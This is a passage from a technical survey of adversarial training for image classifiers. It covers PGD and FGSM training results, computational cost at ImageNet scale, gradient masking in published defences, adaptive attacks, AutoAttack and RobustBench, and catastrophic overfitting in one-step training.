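where the maximum runs over all the tied perturbations. To be sure of lowering the worst-case loss, a step must lower the loss at every one of them. Mądry and colleagues had claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any one maximiser is enough.

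In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher, a co-author, works through it in his slides with the loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss.

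In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. But an update can also raise the worst-case loss when a better step exists. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of one image tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). An update with a learning rate of 0.1 that uses only the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). To first order, the loss falls by 0.5 at the first perturbation but rises by 0.1 at the second, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses by 0.1.

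Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that finds such steps. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it collects a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the two-weight example, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), which leads to the step that lowers both losses.

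Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but near ties can cause the same trouble if an update is large enough to lower one peak below another. Near ties seem to be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima of similar height around each image. Cevher also shows that perturbations from different starting points stayed well apart, with losses clustered far above the clean loss.

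The objection has had limited practical effect so far. On CIFAR-10, the new method was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

Even if every step provably went downhill, training might still not converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied training in which attacker and defender take turns, each responding optimally to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. Ordinary training changes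 the weights only slightly after each attack, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

The case for PGD training in 2017 was mainly experimental. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

### The results of 2017

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. After standard training, this network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used the network that had fallen from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. They then trained both designs against PGD, with 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, and obtained these accuracies:

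| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. The transferred attack on MNIST also used 100 steps and 20 starts, so the 6.4-point gap between 89.3% and 95.7% accuracy shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the network's weights.

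PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. A constructed dataset examined later illustrates one reason such a loss can be unavoidable. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 network's robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Later CIFAR-10 networks have exceeded 70% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

Part of the success on MNIST comes from thresholding pixel values, which suits handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image, and the ReLU after it sets every value below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect, because the output is zero either way. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white,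 so thresholding discards little useful information, but intermediate brightness values matter much more in colour photographs.

Thresholding wasn't enough on its own. Mądry and colleagues built it into networks by hand, along with other features of the robust network, but didn't train these networks adversarially. A simple PGD attack fooled them on every test image.

The protection also depends on the budget used in training. Both networks did at least as well against attacks with smaller budgets, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

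### Why small networks collapsed

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the ℓ∞ balls around some of them. A boundary that avoids all the balls may have to bend many times, which takes a more flexible network.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested networks of increasing size on MNIST. The first had only 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in the layer after them, and the size doubled each time. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image.

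The min-max objective helps explain this collapse. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% for every image has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. A network that classifies clean digits well but gives the correct label a probability of only 1% after an attack has an adversarial loss of 4.6. If a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, it can reach its lowest worst-case loss by giving the same output for every image.

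On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a simple residual network, a design with shortcuts that let values skip layers, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
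| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points but clean accuracy by 7.9. PGD training had lowered the simple network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points, and on this dataset the extra capacity mostly reduced that loss. Width also helped against transferred attacks. On PGD examples from a separately trained copy, accuracy was 57.7% for the simple network and 64.2% for the wide one.

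Width alone gave little protection against PGD, since the wide network with standard training kept only 3.5% accuracy under attack. Training on FGSM examples gave no protection against PGD at either width, which matters for attempts to reduce the computation adversarial training requires.

### Counting the computation

A step of standard training takes one forward and one backward run through the network, and so does each PGD step. With $K$ attack steps, one update therefore takes

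$$K \text{ passes for the attack} + 1 \text{ pass for the weights} = K + 1$$

where a "pass" means one forward and one backward run. The CIFAR-10 setting of 7 steps needs 8 passes where standard training needs 1, and the MNIST setting of 40 steps needs 41. FGSM training has $K = 1$, which gives the factor of two from 2014. The count slightly overstates the cost, because a program can skip the weight gradients during the attack.

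Larger networks multiply this computation. The computation in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so a layer with ten times as many of both needs about 100 times as much. Training the wide CIFAR-10 network against PGD therefore took up to about 800 times as much computation per image as standard training of the simple network.

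The attack steps for an image must run one after another, since each starts from the result of the previous one. More processors can handle more images at once but can't shorten that sequence.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Standard training on CIFAR-10 took little compute, so using eight times as much was still practical. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, and they are much larger. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first PGD training at this scale, which used 53 parallel workers, including three backups. It gives the training time as roughly that of standard training multiplied by the number of attack steps.

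Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained against projected gradient descent with 30 steps of one brightness level each and a budget of 16 levels. They divided each batch of 4,096 images among 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Training for 110 epochs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101, a residual network with 101 layers, and about 52 hours for the 152-layer version.

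| Network | Hours on 128 GPUs | GPU-hours | Days on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 38 | 4,864 | 203 |
| ResNet-152 | 52 | 6,656 | 277 |

By the count above, each update took 31 passes. If computing time were the only factor, standard training of ResNet-101 on the same hardware would have taken about an hour and a quarter.

The larger network, ResNet-152, kept 52.5% accuracy against 10-step PGD attacks, and the smaller one kept 49.7%. These attacks aimed at a random wrong label, which is harder for the attacker than causing any mistake. Xie and colleagues then added layers that smooth out noise in the network's internal values. This raised ResNet-152's accuracy to 55.7% against 10-step attacks, but it fell to 42.6% against 2,000-step attacks.

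Later researchers made larger runs possible mainly by using fewer attack steps and smaller images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with about one billion weights, a network that cuts each image into square patches and compares them with one another. In a long first stage, they trained it on 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images. They used 2 PGD steps and shrank the images to 84×84 pixels, which gives 36 patches of 14×14 pixels instead of the 256 in a 224×224 image. A much shorter second stage used larger images and 3 steps.

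The whole run took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much, which they considered infeasible. Even with their savings, they estimate that training at this scale takes on the order of thousands of processor-days. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 59.6% to 71.0%.

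Their smaller experiments qualify the 2017 finding about capacity, because a larger network was of little use without more varied images to train on. They first trained three sizes of transformer, labelled B, L and H from smallest to largest, on only ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories. Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 52.5% for B, 54.7% for L and 54.9% for H, although each increase in size took about 3.4 times as much computation. When they added ImageNet-21K, a set of about 13 million images, and trained for longer, L reached 58.3% and H 60.5%.

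Most researchers work at a much smaller scale, and they still cut the number of attack steps first. For its ImageNet experiments, *Generalist++* (2025) reduced the PGD steps from 10 to 3, which cut the passes per update from 11 to 4. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) applied adversarial training to a finished model with 20 billion weights that handles both images and text. The training used 2 PGD steps and ran on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. It processed 24 images at a time for 9,000 updates, or 216,000 images, compared with 5.12 billion samples in the 2024 run.

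In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) updated only about 5% of the weights in transformers that had already had standard training. They chose the weights with the largest gradients during a first epoch of adversarial training. On one CIFAR-10 network, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Updating fewer weights saved memory, and the method fitted on a single consumer graphics card. Its robust accuracy came close to or exceeded that of full adversarial training. But every update still included the PGD attack and a full backward pass, so the number of arithmetic operations stayed the same.

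## Defences that passed these attacks and failed stronger ones

FGSM and PGD became the standard first tests of a new defence because they are easy to run and take little computation. Both need only the input gradient, and libraries such as CleverHans provided ready-made versions. The 2017 conjecture that a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other first-order attacks gave researchers another reason to use PGD.

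A good score under PGD proves only that one search, with one set of settings, failed to find adversarial examples. An attacker needs a single method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Three studies re-tested published defences with stronger attacks:

- Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on misleading gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.
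- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from ICLR and two similar conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, aiming for one per underlying idea. They circumvented all 13.
- Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested 49 models from recent papers. They used public copies, copies from the developers, or versions they retrained themselves. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for 8.

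### How a defence can mask its gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients point an attack in the wrong direction, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues attribute it to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode. The table shows four of the ICLR defences that did not use adversarial training.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
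|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves an image towards a more probable one before classifying it | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other defence kept only 15% at about half that budget, though this was not much less than originally claimed.

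Thermometer encoding contains a non-differentiable step. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. The developers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but they only hid the gradient from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and substituted a smooth function of similar shape to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples.

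The developers had reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% from PGD training alone. They had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, even for the same image, so a single gradient may mostly reflect the random draw. Evaluators therefore average the gradient over many draws at every step. If the draws are independent, averaging ten of them cuts the random part to about a third. Averaging reduced one defence, which randomly switches off units in the network, to 0% accuracy. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Evaluators can detect randomness by classifying the same unaltered image repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a randomised digit classifier and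 found that it misclassified clean images 5–10% of the time.

Gradients can vanish when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, only about $10^{-30}$ of it remains. The PixelDefend paper describes gradients through its whole procedure as too hard to compute for this reason. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by approximating the gradient instead of working back through every stage.

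Saturated outputs make the gradient vanish in an ordinary network too. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For an image with correct label $y$, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the scores for three labels are 10, 7 and 5, and the first label is correct. Its probability is about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted label the same for every image, so the network is no more robust than before. But the wrong labels now have probabilities around $10^{-130}$ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

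Croce and Hein found this failure in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%. An evaluator can detect saturation by counting the zeros in the gradient, or by dividing all the scores by a constant and running PGD again. The division can't change any prediction, so if the measured robust accuracy falls, the first measurement was too high.

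### Signs that a PGD result is unreliable

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking, whatever its source:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
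- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

An attack that searches properly should do better with more information, more steps or more freedom, but in each of these cases it does not. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its developers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%. The adversarially trained network of 2014 showed a similar but smaller gap.

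A defence based on error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. Robust accuracy that high is impossible, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give this grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be robust on at most 10% of the images. The defence's developers had taken the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to numerically unstable logarithms in the code. At a budget of 0.031, they reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%.

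The absence of these signs doesn't show that a defence is sound. Researchers began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that they don't cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own 2019 evaluation checklist, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some developers went through that checklist item by item. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), for example, reports tests with PGD, a margin-based attack, transferred examples and random search. This is better than a single PGD run, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness.

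### Why adaptive evaluations still failed

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the 13 defences they examined had therefore already faced an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with well-known techniques and concluded that the fault lay in how researchers had run the evaluations.

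One defence trained several networks together to make different mistakes. Its reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 came from a poorly run PGD attack with 10 steps. Lengthening the steps alone nearly halved that accuracy. Taking more steps lowered it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and using three random starts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, brought it to 0%.

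In another case, the developers' version of ℓ∞ PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a network is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be smaller than $10^{-5}$, so the steps become tiny. PGD succeeded on only 8.5% of images with cross-entropy but on over 32% with a margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues expect the two losses to give results within a few percentage points of each other, so they inspected the code.

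An attack with a correct optimiser can also fail if its loss doesn't measure whether the label changes. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence to hold up, because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right. It used ten adversarially trained detectors, one per class, and in one version the highest detector score decided the label. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do that by raising all ten scores equally, which leaves the label unchanged. A better attack picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

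Even an evaluation that uses a correct loss needs to compare the network with and without the defence. One defence blended each image with other images and averaged the predictions. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying network, already trained with a form of adversarial training, reached 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all of the robustness came from that training.

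### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in their 2020 study to avoid these mistakes without manual tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. In the version that RobustBench uses, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. The last column of the table shows each attack's worst result on the 46 models in the study's main tables. This is the largest number of points by which a model's robust accuracy under that attack exceeded its lowest under any of the four.

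| Attack | Method | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted margin loss | 100 gradient steps towards each of nine wrong labels | 12 points |
| FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Up to 5,000 queries with random square-shaped changes, no gradients | 71 points |

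Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, but on every model at least one attack worked much better. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest against nearly every network, although it uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD replaces plain PGD's fixed step size with one that starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved and the step size didn't change at the previous check, which helps to break the cycles that trap fixed-step PGD. The long early steps explore the ε-ball, and the later ones, which can shrink to ε/128, refine the best result. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement.

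The alternative loss addresses saturation. For an image with correct label $y$, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. For the scores 10, 7 and 5 it equals −3/5, or −0.6. After multiplying every score by 100 it is −300/500, which is again −0.6, so a defence can't hide its gradient by scaling up its scores. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant with the same property.

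The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the new step rule did. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy. Switching to Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00%, while keeping the fixed step and switching the loss to DLR lowered it to 50.47%. Both changes together lowered it to 48.53%.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks much less than that of other defences. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. In the main list of CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the ten most robust each lost less than 5 percentage points, and Croce and Hein attribute the best results to variations on adversarial training. Several defences whose developers claimed record robustness were less robust than the 2017 method from Mądry and colleagues.

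### What an automatic test can miss

Four defences appear in both 2020 studies, which allows a rough comparison of AutoAttack with attacks people designed for a particular defence. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different training loss | 31.4% | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Several networks trained to differ | 30.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
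| ME-Net: drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 40.8% | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 52.4% | 18.50% | 0.16% |

The two teams sometimes used different networks or budgets. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to ME-Net's randomness by averaging 20 gradients at each step. Even so, AutoAttack nearly matched the tailored attacks on the first three defences and did better on the adversarially trained ME-Net.

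AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients from 20,000 random points around the image at each step. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

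RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* described in 2026 as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, deals with this limit by restricting which models may enter. In the paper that introduced it, Croce and colleagues admit a classifier only if

- its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- it gives the same output every time for the same image;
- it doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

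These rules exclude the main designs that mask gradients. They also exclude any sound defence that uses randomness or optimisation, and Croce and colleagues accept this bias until someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. Developers must also publish a paper describing their method and share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily without its weights, marked as unverified.

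The three rules do not exclude every misleading model, since a k-winners-take-all network can satisfy them all. AutoAttack therefore checks for the second of the five warning signs, and prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the k-winners-take-all network was the only entry with this warning. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

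Developers may also tune their defences to a fixed test. RobustBench accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's four hand-picked attacks with a program that chooses the combination, and tested it on RobustBench models. Attacks can also overfit to the model they are tested on. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, the best attack on the leaderboard beat the second best by only 0.03 points, so Croce and colleagues advise testing a new attack on many models.

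### Using PGD as a baseline

PGD is still a sensible first check because it can show with little computation that a defence fails. If the defence holds, the result deserves some trust only after the attack has converged with several step sizes, random starts and more than one loss. The evaluator should attack the whole system, including any image preprocessing, and also run a gradient-free attack. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack down doesn't make a model more robust. The next test is AutoAttack, followed by an attack designed for the specific defence.

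FGSM is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but comparing its result with PGD's can still expose a problem. Lin's doctoral thesis on networks trained with one-step attacks, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), uses FGSM this way and also tests with AutoAttack. Adversarial training still runs FGSM or PGD in its inner loop, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD.

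## Training against one-step attacks to save computation

FGSM training takes about a quarter of the computation of the seven-step PGD training of 2017, but it is no use if the network has no robustness to PGD, as with the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM. Since 2016, researchers have looked for ways to train robust networks while keeping the computation low.

### ImageNet training and label leaking

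Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3 classifier on 50 machines and replaced half the images in every batch of 32 with adversarial versions. They made these by taking one gradient step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They drew a new budget of up to 16 brightness levels for each image, because networks trained at a fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

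| Test images | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step to the least likely class, 16 levels | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps to the least likely class, 16 levels | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method, 16 levels | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images. Adversarial training gave almost no protection against iterated attacks, and under the basic iterative method the network did slightly worse than the standard one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, which took much more computation and produced no robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

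When they trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, accuracy was much higher on the adversarial images than on the clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after an attack that did not.

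The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that. The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used iterated attacks or attacks that don't need the true label, so they advised evaluators to replace the true label with the network's prediction.

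That advice may not be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never used the true labels. After one-step training, the gradients at the clean and altered images were slightly negatively correlated for a range of small budgets. The paper's explanation is that training changes the loss so that an FGSM step, which should raise it, can lower it and make the image easier to classify. On this account, the network doesn't need to infer the label from the perturbation.

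### Networks that spoil the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training permits this. The training loss is low if the network is robust everywhere in the ball. It is equally low if FGSM simply fails to find the bad points:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The weights determine both the network's answers and the gradient that the attack follows, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its objective in a way its designer did not intend.

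Suppose an attacker can change one brightness value by δ, between −1 and 1, and the network's loss is

$$L(\delta) = 0.1 + 0.1\delta + \delta^2 - 1.1\delta^3$$

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The loss there is 0.1, the same as on the clean image, and the correct label has a probability of 90%. At δ = −1 the loss is 2.1 and the probability is only 12%. A network with a constant loss of 0.1 would be completely robust, but its FGSM training loss would be the same as this network's.

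Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the ImageNet network from 2016. The loss after one step was 19% of the loss after an iterated attack for a standard Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard network, so its loss had not become flat.

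Attacks transferred from other networks exposed the weakness of one-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step examples at a budget of 16/256 caused 26.6% error on the adversarially trained network when computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% when computed from the gradient of a standard Inception v4. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those from a standard Inception v3. This suggests that training had made the network's gradient less useful for finding attacks, because learning to resist perturbations should not make them less effective against a network that had never seen them.

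A small random step before computing the gradient moves the attack away from the misleading region. In the example above, the slope is negative at every δ below about −0.05, so a gradient step from any start in that range leads towards −1. A uniformly random start is in that range nearly half the time. Tramèr and colleagues report that their random-step attack did much better than FGSM at the same budget, on networks with and without adversarial training.

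"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proposed taking some of the adversarial examples used in training from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. One of the paper's networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the defenders' weights. This is evidence of robustness to transferred attacks, which the method was designed for, but not to an attacker who runs PGD on the network itself.

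### Reusing gradients and starting at random

"Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps several attack steps but gets a weight update out of each. PGD training makes no use of the weight gradient until the attack is over, although each attack step could compute it in the same pass. In free training, the program processes a batch as follows:

1. Compute both gradients at the current altered images.
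2. Update the weights with the weight gradient and the perturbations with the input gradient.
3. Repeat with the same batch and the new perturbations.

If the program repeats each batch eight times and goes through the training set an eighth as many times, it needs no more forward and backward passes than standard training. The drawbacks are that each perturbation comes from slightly outdated weights and the network sees the same images several times in a row.

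Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to a single step in 2020. Their method, FGSM-RS, adds uniform random noise to the image, computes the gradient there, takes one sign step and clips the result to the ball. It takes the same two passes as FGSM. The random start makes it harder for training to weaken the attack, because the gradient would have to be misleading at most starting points, not just at the clean image.

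### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that a network trained against one-step attacks may train well for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on clean images stays high, and accuracy under FGSM may rise above clean accuracy, so the training loss doesn't reveal the failure.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, show that a random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS and compared the most robust checkpoint with the final one:

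| Checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

Someone who looked only at the first two columns would choose the final network.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255, which a robust network would withstand at least as well. The network had learned to classify images correctly at about the distance of its training examples, but the loss rose between the original image and that distance. PGD finds this region because it takes shorter steps.

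Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that the network develops one pathway for the content of the image and another for the FGSM perturbation, which reveals the correct label. This is close to the 2016 explanation of label leaking. When they trained collapsed networks further on clean images, the overfitting went away for a time and then tended to come back, which fits the comparison. The comparison describes the end state well but doesn't by itself explain why a network that has been robust for many epochs changes so abruptly.

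### Aligning gradients and adding noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020. As You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it, the method adds a term to the training objective that rewards a high cosine between gradients at neighbouring points:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)$$

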